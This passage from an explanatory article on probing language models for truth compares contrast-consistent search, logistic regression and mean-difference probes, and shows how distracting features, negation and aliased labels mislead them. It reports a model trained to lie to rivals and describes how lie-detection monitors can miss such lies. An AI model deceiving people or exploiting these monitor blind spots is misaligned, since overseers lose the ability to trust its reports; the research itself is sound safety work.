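The confidence loss was originally meant to stop the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Schouten and Bloem tried to prevent this without it, by fixing the length of w and excluding directions in which the training data doesn't vary, but neither change made up for its absence. They argue that a probe with a w of fixed length can only give confident probabilities if its scores are large, which requires a direction along which the activations vary a lot. On the film reviews, probes trained with the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance.

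The consistency loss can be low even along a direction with almost no variation. Both halves of a contrast pair score close to zero there, so their probabilities are close to 0.5 and sum to about one, whatever the direction represents. The confidence loss favours directions along which the two halves differ strongly. This helps because contrast pairs usually differ most in the feature the researcher intended, but if some other feature causes a larger difference, the confidence loss will steer the probe towards that feature instead.

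### Banana and Shed

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distracting features to ordinary prompts for Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL (a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions). They trained CCS from 50 random starts and reported every run, not only the one with the lowest loss. For comparison, they applied two other unsupervised methods to the differences between the halves of each pair: principal component analysis (PCA), which classifies by the direction of greatest variance, and k-means, which divides the data into two clusters.

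The first experiment used IMDb reviews and Chinchilla-70B. Both prompts in a pair contained the same review, but one ended by calling its sentiment "positive" and the other "negative". Farquhar and colleagues then added a random word to the end of both prompts, "Banana" for half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest.

The unsupervised methods classified the sentiment of the reviews well without the extra word, but their accuracy fell to about 50 per cent when it was added. PCA and k-means mostly separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts instead. CCS results depended on the random initialisation, and many runs identified the extra word with 100 per cent accuracy.

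CCS can do this even though both halves of a pair end in the same word. An invented two-dimensional example shows how. Suppose the first dimension records whether the last word is "Banana", and "positive" and "negative" affect the second dimension only when "Banana" follows.

| End of the text | Activation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| "positive. Banana" | (5, 3) | (2, 0.5) |
| "negative. Banana" | (5, 1) | (2, −0.5) |
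| "positive. Shed" | (1, 2) | (−2, −0.5) |
| "negative. Shed" | (1, 2) | (−2, 0.5) |

Normalisation subtracts the average effect of "positive" and "negative", which is too little for the Banana prompts and too much for the Shed prompts. A probe that reads only the second dimension therefore scores 0.5 and −0.5 on every Banana pair and −0.5 and 0.5 on every Shed pair. Its probabilities sum to one, and multiplying w by ten makes them 0.993 and 0.007. It labels every Banana review "positive", whatever the reviewer thought of the film. Any feature of the question that changes how the model represents the answer word can produce such a probe.

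The result varied between models and datasets. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, Chinchilla-70B showed roughly the same pattern, although accuracy was low even without the extra word. On DBpedia, where the task is to choose the topic of a text, PCA and k-means still found the right answer, but CCS found it only on some runs. The extra word affected T5-FLAN-XXL less, though some CCS runs still produced predictions that matched it.

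### Alice's opinions

Real datasets rarely contain random words like "Banana", so the second experiment put an opinion in the prompt instead. Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla-70B a film review with a statement that Alice, an expert whom everyone copied, thought the review was positive (or negative). They chose her opinion at random. CCS, PCA and k-means predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. This time, CCS gave much the same result from every random start.

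One sentence stating Alice's opinion was enough to produce the effect in Chinchilla-70B and T5-11B. For T5-FLAN-XXL, Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat her opinion in several sentences. They suspect that instruction training had made the model somewhat more robust.

The experiment shows that these probes found something other than sentiment, but not that they found the model's representation of what Alice believes. Farquhar and colleagues warn in a footnote that the probe may only detect whether two words match. If Alice's opinion is "positive", the half of the pair that ends in "positive" contains that word twice, while the other half contains both "positive" and "negative". Exactly one half of every pair therefore has a match, which is all that the loss requires.

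Word matching can't explain the third experiment, where Alice never gives an opinion on the test question. The prompt shows her choosing the topics of three short texts from DBpedia, and a fourth text is the test. She answers correctly except when the topic is a company, because, according to the prompt, she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues fixed the sign of each probe using only the other half, so a probe that followed Alice would be wrong about companies.

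On Chinchilla-70B, nearly half of the CCS runs predicted Alice's wrong answer on company texts but did well on other texts. The other runs gave the correct topic, as PCA and k-means did. A linear probe trained on the same activations with the same loss could therefore find either answer, depending on its random initialization. The effect did not appear in the other models. Probes on T5-FLAN-XXL were accurate with either version of Alice, and those on T5-11B seemed mostly to detect whether the text was about a company.

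### The wording of the prompt

In the last of these experiments, Farquhar and colleagues inserted no distraction. They gave Chinchilla-70B questions from TruthfulQA, which tend to elicit common misconceptions from models, and paired each with either a true or a false answer. With the default prompt, they asked only whether the answer was true. In a second version, they first instructed the model to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths, and in a third they attributed the same instructions to a Professor Smith. Accuracy was lower with the default prompt than with the other two, especially for PCA and k-means. Results on the T5 models were less systematic, and T5-11B mostly performed at chance.

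This result is weaker evidence than the Alice experiments that CCS finds the wrong feature, because the instructions may have changed what the model computed. True and false answers did form clearer clusters in the activations when the instructions were present. But the result does show that the wording of a prompt affects what CCS finds, and without labels researchers have no principled way to choose the wording.

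### How logistic regression did on the same activations

Farquhar and colleagues also trained LR on the labelled activations and treated its accuracy as an upper bound. They report that it worked well in all their experiments, including those where the unsupervised probes followed Banana or Alice. For T5-11B on DBpedia with the extra words, every unsupervised method was close to chance, while LR solved the task. They took this to mean that the information was present but not prominent enough for unsupervised methods to find.

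However, these LR figures are accuracies on the training data, where LR can fit even random labels, so they don't prove that the activations encoded the answer. Two other results are better evidence of this. In the Alice experiment with Chinchilla-70B, a plot of the activations showed the reviews grouped first by Alice's opinion and then, within each group, by sentiment. On the unmodified prompts of Burns and colleagues, LR averaged 83.7 per cent on held-out questions, over 12 percentage points more than CCS.

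The three unsupervised methods also behaved alike in most of these tests, and CCS and PCA agreed on individual questions more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. Because PCA does not use the logic of negation, this similarity supports the conclusion from the film reviews and city statements that CCS mainly finds prominent differences between the halves of a pair.

### Simple statements and their negations

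CCS can also fail without anyone inserting a distraction. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained CCS probes on LLaMA-30b with pairs of statements about science and companies, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probes reached a low loss, but their accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent, effectively no better than chance.

| Layer | Loss | Accuracy | Mean output, affirmative statements | Mean output, negated statements |
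|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

In layers 56 and 60, the probes had learned to detect negation. They gave nearly every affirmative statement a probability close to 1 and nearly every negated one a probability close to 0, although only about half of each group was true. In layer 52, they reached a low loss in some other way, but were no more accurate. Levinstein and Herrmann had normalised the two halves as Burns and colleagues recommend, but the probes could still detect negation.

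The probes in the table were small neural networks with 100 hidden units. A linear probe could hardly produce mean outputs of 0.99 and 0.01, because after centring its average score equals the bias for both affirmative and negated statements. A neural network can, because it can also respond to differences in how the two groups are spread out. Levinstein and Herrmann describe similar outcomes across the methods they tried but give figures only for the networks. Linear CCS works on at least some simple statements, since Schouten and Bloem found that it was 99 per cent accurate on cities.

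Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that no test of coherence could isolate truth. Their example is the property "true and commonly believed". For any statement, the probabilities of having and lacking this property sum to one, just as the probabilities of truth and falsehood do.

This argument needs a small correction for CCS, which uses the same probe on both halves of a pair. If a statement is true but few people believe it, neither the statement nor its negation is "true and commonly believed". A probe for that property would therefore give both halves a low probability, which violates the consistency condition. But the other example, "believed by most people", still works. On questions where most people have an opinion, exactly one half of each pair has this property, so CCS can't distinguish it from truth, even when most people are wrong.

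### Do labels solve the problem?

Labels solve part of this problem. Farquhar and colleagues assigned "Banana" and Alice's stated opinions at random, so a probe that followed either would get about half of the labelled reviews wrong. Its loss would be high, and LR training would move it away from that solution. But labels can't rule out a feature that coincides with truth throughout the training data.

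Levinstein and Herrmann found this with supervised probes too. They trained neural-network probes on labelled affirmative statements, and the probe on layer 56 correctly classified 82.1 per cent of unfamiliar scientific statements but only 37.3 per cent of negated scientific statements. "True and contains no negation" would have fitted the training labels perfectly, as would "true and expressed in the style of Wikipedia". Adding the affirmative scientific statements and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to 56.8 per cent.

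More varied training data can remove some of these coincidences. Bürger and colleagues designed a probe to handle both affirmative and negated statements, and it reached 94 per cent accuracy on simple statements. Negated sentences also help to separate truth from the probability of the text, because negation reverses the correlation between the two.

Marks and Tegmark made a dataset called "likely" to study text probability separately. It has 10,000 pieces of text that make no factual claim, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, according to LLaMA-13B. A probe trained on this dataset learns about probability but not truth, so researchers can compare it with probes trained on true and false statements.

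Jayabahu (2026) studied the most extreme case, which he calls perfect aliasing, in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. In his game, a language model is given a secret value of 0 or 1 and should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so an LR probe trained only on conversations with allies gets identical labels whether the researcher intends it to detect the truth or the required answer, and adding more of these conversations wouldn't change that.

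With a rival, the required answer is always the opposite of the truth. Jayabahu used AUROC to measure how well the probes ranked these conversations. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with a true value of 1 scores above a randomly chosen case with a true value of 0, so 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. He used a version of Gemma-2-9B that he had trained with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 over three training runs. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same test activations.

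Someone who had only the ally-trained probe might have wrongly concluded that the model no longer represented the truth when it lied. Good results on more conversations with allies wouldn't have revealed the problem. In a related test on Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both 100 per cent accurate on conversations with allies. On the same set of conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

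A probe trained on perfectly aliased features doesn't always follow the wrong one. In two models that had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the true value, the ally-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. The prompts in this experiment stated the secret value, so the successful probe, which was also trained on labelled conversations with rivals, may have read a retained copy of the prompt. That probe also had about twice as many training examples as the ally-trained probe. Someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may not have any labelled conversations with rivals.

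Recent evidence also comes from models playing characters with false beliefs. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters such as conspiracy theorists, and tested eight existing lie-detection probes on them. Many failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona. They call for training data that breaks the correlation between truth and other concepts. Labels make this possible, but researchers still have to think of the concepts to separate from truth.

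### Attempts to repair CCS

Several variants of CCS are designed to keep it from finding distracting features. In 2024, Walter Laurito and colleagues proposed Cluster-Norm, which sorts the activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately. In the invented example above, if the clusters were the Banana prompts and the Shed prompts, and we centred the "positive" and "negative" halves of each cluster separately, every activation would become (0, 0), leaving nothing for a probe to confuse with sentiment. Schouten and Bloem report that the procedure improved the accuracy of CCS in various settings. However, it depends on the clustering picking out the distracting feature.

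Schouten and Bloem's own variant addresses the dependence on random starts. They argue that CCS should look for directions along which the two halves of a pair vary a lot but in opposite ways. One version of their method finds the w of fixed length that makes the average of

(w·x⁺)(w·x⁻)

as negative as possible. This is an eigenvalue problem, a standard calculation with an exact solution, so every run gives the same result. On datasets where CCS was already reliable, the new method matched its accuracy. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, CCS accuracy at the answer token ranged from 49 to 90 per cent depending on the start, and the new method reached 82 per cent.

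The new method would still fail the Banana test in the invented example. For every pair, the product above is 4 along the first dimension and −0.25 along the second, so the method would choose the second, as CCS can.

But the calculation also gives a list of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the halves of the pairs contrast along it. If one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, the pairs probably differ in a single feature. If several are similar, a researcher has reason to suspect that CCS found a feature other than truth. Schouten and Bloem found that the eigenvalues were closer together on the datasets where CCS was unreliable.

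One of these was COPA, where the task is to choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The strongest direction was only 53 per cent accurate. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme scores and found that the direction tracked sentiment, separating "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious", for instance. The second direction predicted the correct choice with 70 per cent accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run. So one of the directions did track truth, but the researchers had to inspect examples and check against labels to know which.

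Even with more stable training, CCS is less accurate than some newer methods. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compares CCS with ICM, another unsupervised method. CCS accuracy was 67 per cent on the mathematics problems of GSM8K and 63 per cent on TruthfulQA, while ICM reached 77 and 91 per cent. The CCS results used the best layer and the better sign for each dataset, which gave CCS an advantage.

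Other variants add consistency conditions. VINC-S, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2024, favours probes that give the same answer to different phrasings of a question, and can also use labels. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, check CCS probes on matched harmful and safe statements, each followed by "Yes" or "No". A consistent probe should give similar probabilities to agreeing with the safe statement and to rejecting the harmful one. As a control, they replace "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In models that had separated the statements consistently, this made the results worse, which suggests the probes were responding to the meaning of the negation and not just to an extra word. The method evaluates CCS probes, and Sadiekh and colleagues say they did not aim to make the probes more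 accurate.

These conditions can exclude features like Banana, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that any number of them would isolate what the model knows. If Alice believes that a review is positive, she also rejects the claim that it is negative and agrees with a paraphrase of her view. An accurate representation of her beliefs will therefore be as consistent as the model's own knowledge. Collin Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few such features, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet.

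## How similar are the directions that the probes find?

In published comparisons, the average cosine between LR and MM directions trained on the same activations ranges from 0.07 to 0.99. No published study seems to report the cosine between a CCS direction and either of the other two on truth data. These numbers are hard to interpret on their own, because a cosine depends on the scale of each dimension, and two probes whose directions have a low cosine can still classify every statement the same way.

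### What counts as a high cosine

In thousands of dimensions, two directions chosen at random are almost perpendicular. If the first axis lies along one of them, the cosine between them is the first coordinate of the other, scaled to length one. The squares of that other direction's d coordinates sum to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. The cosine is therefore as likely to be negative as positive, and its typical size is about 1/√d, which is 0.031 for 1,024 dimensions, 0.016 for 4,096 and 0.011 for 8,192.

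In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.4 between two probes' directions is about 26 times the typical size for random directions, so the similarity is almost certainly not due to chance. But the angle between them is still 66 degrees, and only 16 per cent (0.4²) of one direction's squared length lies along the other, so the probes may not be interchangeable.

The random baseline can be too low because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, estimate that their activations have fewer than 200 effective dimensions out of 8,192. Two unrelated directions within the same 200 dimensions would have a typical cosine of 1/√200, or about 0.07, more than six times the baseline for all 8,192 dimensions.

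### Scaling and centring

Rescaling the activations can change the cosine between the LR and MM directions without changing either probe's verdicts. Researchers often standardise activations before fitting LR, which includes dividing each dimension by its standard deviation. Suppose the first dimension has a standard deviation of 10 and the second has a standard deviation of 1. If LR finds the weights (1, 1) on the standardised activations, and the mean difference lies entirely along the first dimension, the cosine between the two directions is 0.71. To use the same LR probe on the original activations, we divide each weight by the standard deviation of its dimension, which gives (0.1, 1) and lowers the cosine to 0.10.

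A comparison therefore has to express both directions in the same coordinates and state which ones. Said and colleagues convert their LR weights back to the original coordinates before computing cosines. This conversion matters for any study that standardises the data for only one method. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), for example, standardise it for LR but not for MM in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*.

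Centring matters less for LR and MM. Subtracting the same vector from every activation doesn't change the mean difference, and an LR probe with a bias can absorb the shift. CCS is more complicated because it centres the "Yes" and "No" activations separately. Anyone comparing it with MM has to decide whether to compute the MM direction after the same centring. They also have to either use labels to fix the sign of the CCS direction or ignore the sign of the cosine.

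### Different directions with the same verdicts

Two probes with directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they point in roughly opposite directions. But if the data do not vary in the second coordinate, centring makes that coordinate zero for every statement, so both probes score each statement by its first coordinate and give identical verdicts.

The opposite can also happen. The directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. If the second coordinate has a standard deviation 100 times that of the first, and the two are uncorrelated, the scores mostly reflect the second coordinate, to which the probes give opposite weights. The correlation between their scores is then −0.98. (In the earlier example with famous cities, LR and MM had a cosine of 0.81 but a correlation of only 0.33 within each class.)

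The covariance-weighted cosine avoids both problems. For two directions a and b, and data with covariance Σ, it is

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

The covariance-weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores, because its numerator is their covariance and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations. For the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3), it is 1 when only the first coordinate varies. Rescaling a dimension and adjusting the weights to match doesn't change it. But it depends on the statements used to compute it, so two probes can have a value near 1 on sentences about cities and near 0 on sentences about chemistry.

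### Predicting how well a probe transfers

Ying and colleagues used this measure, which they call Mahalanobis cosine similarity, to compare LR probes trained on different kinds of truth. They wrote or adapted true and false statements of five kinds: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They also collected two kinds of lie, including cases where the model changed its answer to agree with the user. They trained a probe on each dataset at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested it on the others.

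The plain cosine was near zero for most pairs of datasets, whether or not the probes transferred well. A probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements, while one trained on lies that agree with the user had an AUROC of 0.60 on definitional statements. Across all pairs, the covariance-weighted cosine explained 98 per cent of the variance in AUROC, compared with 56 per cent for the plain cosine. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the weighted cosine explained at least 95 per cent and the plain cosine between 1 and 55 per cent.

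Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, prove why the relationship is so close. They assume that true and false test statements are equally common and that the scores within each class are normally distributed. Let s be the gap between the average true and false scores, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If both classes have the same spread, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2). If the probe trained on the test domain separates its statements almost perfectly, the covariance-weighted cosine between the two probes is about s/√(4 + s²). The two quantities rise almost in proportion over most of their range:

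| s | Covariance-weighted cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

So the R² of 0.98 is largely a consequence of the mathematics, not a discovery about how language models represent truth. It also can't be used to predict transfer to a new domain, because the calculation needs a probe trained on labelled statements from that domain, and with those labels one could measure the AUROC directly. The result is still a good reason to distrust the plain cosine as a measure of whether probes do the same job.

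Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found that most pairs of truth probes trained on different tasks had a cosine below 0.5, and concluded that models have no universal truth direction. But low cosines are limited evidence for this, because the plain cosine had a correlation of only 0.59 with transfer and so explained about 35 per cent of the variance. Ying and colleagues could also train a single probe that did well on all their datasets, even though many of the separate probes had near-zero cosines with each other.

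### Measured cosines between methods

The comparisons above use one method on different data. Published cosines between different methods on the same data are rarer, and few of them concern truth. The table gives averages over layers, and the values for instruction conflict are averages of absolute cosines.

| Study | Model | Concept | Directions | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbster and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | honesty of responses | LR and MM | 0.94 |
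| Herbster and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | honesty of responses | LR and MM | 0.80 |
| Herbster and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | compassion (not truth) | LR and MM | 0.99 |
| Herbster and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | compassion (not truth) | LR and MM | 0.98 |
| *How Language Models Choose Sides* | Llama-3.1-8B | instruction conflict (not truth) | LR and MM | 0.07 |
| *How Language Models Choose Sides* | Llama-3.1-8B | instruction conflict (not truth) | MM and corrected MM | 0.02 |
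| *How Language Models Choose Sides* | Llama-3.1-8B | instruction conflict (not truth) | LR and corrected MM | 0.30 |

Herbster and colleagues attribute the lower value for honesty in Qwen to greater overlap between the honest and dishonest responses. They argue that when the classes overlap, LR rotates its boundary to reduce errors, which moves its direction away from the mean difference. This explanation fits the theory, but they did not test it by varying the overlap.

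*How Language Models Choose Sides* used 5,000 examples, slightly more than the 4,096 dimensions of the activations. Random directions in that space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, so the MM and corrected MM directions were barely closer than chance. This can happen even though the corrected direction is just the MM direction multiplied by the inverse covariance. For example, suppose the mean difference is (1, 0.01) and the within-class variances of the two dimensions are 1 and one millionth. Dividing by the variances gives (1, 10,000), which has a cosine of 0.01 with the original.

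The second dimension dominates the corrected direction because the gap between the classes in that dimension, though tiny, is ten times the standard deviation. In this example, the corrected probe is almost perfectly accurate, while plain MM is about 69 per cent accurate. The study found a similar but smaller difference, with a best balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.81 for MM, 0.92 for LR and 0.97 for corrected MM. The near-zero cosine therefore reflects a real difference in how the probes classify examples.

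LR and corrected MM find the same direction in the ideal case, but here the cosine similarity between their directions was only 0.30. A likely reason is that with about as many examples as dimensions, the least variable directions of the covariance matrix are hard to estimate, and inverting the matrix magnifies the errors. The study's stabilising term was only one millionth, so it may have done little to limit these errors.

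The penalty on LR can also affect whether a difference between two directions shows up. Ying and colleagues found that, in the Llama models they studied, training the base model to be a chat assistant made probes for lies that agree with the user less similar to probes for other kinds of truth. In the Qwen models, this drop in similarity appeared only when they raised the penalty from 0.0001 to 1.

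Bajwa and Poesio plot the cosines between five deception probes trained on layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two are MM probes and three are forms of LR, and they differ in whether they use the last token, the average over tokens or a learned weighting of tokens. The probes' performance also shows that their directions aren't interchangeable. Among the last-token probes, LR had a higher AUROC than MM on test examples like the training data (0.996 against 0.948) but a lower one on 742 role-playing responses (0.554 against 0.669). Since AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks the examples, the two directions must rank the responses differently.

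### How much a direction changes when it is refitted

The cosine between two methods' directions might also be low because one or both directions are unstable. If LR directions fitted on different data have a cosine of only 0.5 with each other, a cosine of 0.5 between LR and MM does not show that the two methods detect different features.

Said and colleagues measured this in their study of sentiment by comparing directions from two halves of the data. The table gives the cosines for the final token of the English messages, with 28 or 32 pairs in each half.

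| Model | MM with itself | LR with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| AfroLlama V1 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

In Yoruba the directions were much less stable. For Gemma 4 E2B, the cosines were 0.11 for MM and −0.02 for LR, so the two LR directions were no more alike than random ones. An LR probe trained at the same layer was still 62.5 per cent accurate on new messages, above chance. The comparison somewhat favoured MM, because Said and colleagues chose the layers where MM was most stable on separate data and did not repeat the test where LR was most stable.

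These figures also give a rough estimate of how far apart sampling error alone could push LR and MM. If r is the cosine between the directions from two halves, and doubling the data halves the squared error, the cosine for two full-sized samples should be about 2r/(1 + r). For Gemma 4 E2B in English, that gives 0.92 for MM and 0.68 for LR. If both methods were estimating the same direction with independent errors, the expected cosine between them would be √(0.92 × 0.68), or 0.79. Methods trained on the same examples share some of their errors, so the real figure could be higher. Even so, a cosine of 0.8 from a small dataset may not show that the two methods are estimating different directions.

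A stable direction can also represent the wrong feature. At layer 2 of AfroLlama, using the average over tokens in Yoruba, the MM direction had a cosine of 0.94 with itself on the data used to choose layers. But it had a cosine of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length, so Said and colleagues rejected that layer.

### How many directions can CCS find?

Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023) is the most detailed study of CCS directions. He used UnifiedQA (1,024-dimensional activations) and GPT-J (4,096-dimensional activations), which was trained only to predict text. For each model, he kept only the datasets on which a supervised probe was at least 90 per cent accurate, and ran every experiment with ten random seeds.

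To test stability, Roger trained CCS on the same dataset from each of the ten starting points and compared the directions. He concluded that CCS always found roughly the same direction, and remarked that a cosine of 0.4 is already quite large in so many dimensions. That cosine is 13 times the typical random value in UnifiedQA and 26 times in GPT-J, but it corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees, so the directions can still differ substantially. Roger tested only datasets where CCS was accurate and kept the training data the same, so his test was easier to pass than the one by Said and colleagues.

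Roger also found that one CCS probe trained on all the datasets together was about as accurate as separate probes trained on each. This suggests that CCS finds something the datasets share, though not necessarily the model's beliefs.

Random probes did surprisingly well. Without any training, they averaged 75 per cent accuracy on some of the easier datasets, once Roger had used labels to fix their signs. A rough calculation shows what this implies. Suppose the differences between the halves of the pairs consist of a truth component and normally distributed noise spread over many dimensions. The average accuracy of a random direction is then

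½ + arctan(ρ)/π

where ρ² is the squared size of the truth component divided by the total variance of the noise. An accuracy of 75 per cent requires ρ = 1, so truth would account for half of all the variation between the halves. With such a prominent feature, many directions will partly detect it. CCS was still clearly better than chance directions, and Collin Burns pointed out in a reply that going from 75 to 95 per cent accuracy cuts the errors by a factor of five. The effect isn't specific to truth, either. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* reports about 60 per cent accuracy for random directions at judging which of two situations has higher utility, compared with about 83 per cent for LR.

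Roger then used a procedure suggested by Nora Belrose to look for more directions. He trained a CCS probe, then a second whose direction had to be perpendicular to the first, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on up to 20. Average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. For probes trained on all the UnifiedQA datasets together, it went from 92 per cent in the first round to 91 per cent in the second. Combinations of these directions were often accurate too. Including or leaving out each of the 20 directions gives over a million combinations, so picking one would take at least 20 bits. Roger saw this as a problem for the hope that a few extra bits would be enough to identify the model's beliefs.

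Finally, he deleted a single direction from the activations, the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements. Both CCS and supervised probes trained on what remained were about 50 per cent accurate, no better than guessing.

### Why one deletion removes what 20 probes can read

The last two findings are compatible because an accurate probe only needs to overlap partly with the mean difference, θ. For a probe with direction w, the gap between the average scores on true and false statements is w·θ, so even a small overlap is enough if the noise along w is small. This is how 20 perpendicular probes can each detect truth even though deleting one direction leaves nothing for any linear probe to detect.

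A commenter on *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* gave an example of this kind, in which every coordinate contains the same signal plus a little independent noise. Suppose there are 20 coordinates, the signal is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.5.

- A probe that reads only one coordinate is 97.7 per cent accurate. There are 20 such probes, all perpendicular to each other.
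- Any two of them have a plain cosine of 0, but their scores have a correlation of 0.8, and their verdicts differ on only about 4 per cent of statements.
- The mean difference points along (1, 1, …, 1). Its cosine with each of the 20 probes is 1/√20, or 0.22.
- Deleting one coordinate leaves 19 others that contain the signal.
- Deleting the mean difference subtracts the average of the 20 coordinates from each one. The signal is the same in every coordinate, so it disappears from all of them at once.

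Roger concluded that CCS is inefficient at locating information about truth, because it missed the one direction that contains all of it. The commenter thought this unfair because each single-coordinate probe in the example is almost as accurate as a probe that averages all 20, so there is little reason to expect a training method to find the average.

These experiments are the closest published evidence on how CCS directions compare with MM directions. Deleting the CCS direction lowered accuracy by only one percentage point, but would have reduced it to chance if that direction were the same as the mean difference. The squared cosines between 20 perpendicular directions and any single direction cannot sum to more than 1, so at most three of Roger's 20 can have a cosine above 0.5 with the mean difference, and the rest must be at least 60 degrees away from it. These results don't give the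 cosine for ordinary CCS, which is the first of the 20. Even if it were 0.9, deleting the CCS direction would leave 44 per cent of the mean difference's length, which could be enough for an accurate probe if there is little noise.

Roger notes that deleting the direction LR finds leaves about as much information behind as deleting the one CCS finds. Ying and colleagues also found that LR leaves information behind in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained LR on all their datasets together, deleted the direction it found and repeated the process. The first five directions, all perpendicular to one another, were accurate across the different kinds of truth. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85 per cent on logical statements to 100 per cent on a test about concealing insider trading.

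However, perpendicular directions can also carry different signals. After deleting the directions that worked everywhere or for several kinds of truth, Ying and colleagues trained new probes on one kind at a time. These were accurate on the kind they were trained on and close to chance on the others. A plain cosine of zero doesn't distinguish different signals from copies of the same one, so researchers have to compare the probes' scores on the same statements. Roger did not report this comparison for his 20 probes, though Burns replied that he would treat them as equivalent if they sorted statements in roughly the same way.

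## How often do the probes disagree about individual statements, and about which ones?

On one set of simple statements, LR, MM and CCS probes trained on models with 13 or 70 billion parameters disagreed less than 10 per cent of the time. On school science questions in a smaller model, an MM probe and a CCS probe trained on the same layer disagreed at least 18 per cent of the time. Both figures are limits calculated from the probes' accuracies. Marks and Tegmark, and Schouten and colleagues, tested all three methods on the same statements but reported each probe's accuracy, not how often two probes disagreed.

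### What two accuracies imply

There are only two possible verdicts, so two probes that are both wrong about a statement agree about it. They disagree only when one is right and the other is wrong. If their error rates are a and b, and both are wrong on a share c of the statements, then

disagreement rate = a + b − 2c

If two probes have error rates of 5 and 7 per cent, they disagree on between 2 and 12 per cent of statements. The rate is lowest, at 5 + 7 − 10 = 2 per cent, when the less accurate probe repeats all of the other's mistakes, and highest when they never make the same mistake. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.07 = 0.35 per cent of statements, and they disagree on 5 + 7 − 0.7 = 11.3 per cent. This is close to the maximum because two accurate probes with independent errors are rarely wrong about the same statement.

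When the three probes do not all give a statement the same true-or-false label, one differs from the other two, so exactly two of the three pairs disagree. The share of statements on which the probes split is therefore half the sum of the three pairwise disagreement rates.

The limits on disagreement become too wide to be useful as accuracy falls. For example, at layer 9 of Llama-2-13B, the LR and MM probes of Schouten and colleagues were both 63 per cent accurate on school science questions, so they could have disagreed on anywhere from 0 to 74 per cent of the questions.

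### Accuracies on shared test sets

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements that compare two numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and tested them on 354 statements about the meanings of Spanish words. With LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, every method was over 95 per cent accurate, so each probe misclassified at most 17 statements and any two disagreed on at most 34 (9.6 per cent).

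Agreement was probably lower in LLaMA-2-7B, where MM was less accurate than LR and CCS on average. Model size doesn't fully explain MM's lower accuracy, because MM also did poorly on the 70-billion-parameter model when Marks and Tegmark trained the probe on sentences about cities and their negations. It did well on that model after training on number comparisons, and they could not explain the difference.

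Schouten and colleagues used harder material in their 2024 study. One dataset, EntailmentBank, has school science questions, each with a proposed answer that is labeled "correct" or "incorrect" in the prompt. The other, SNLI, has claims about a picture that the model can't see. Both can include premises, statements that support or contradict the answer or claim. For example, "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" helps determine which month has New York's shortest day.

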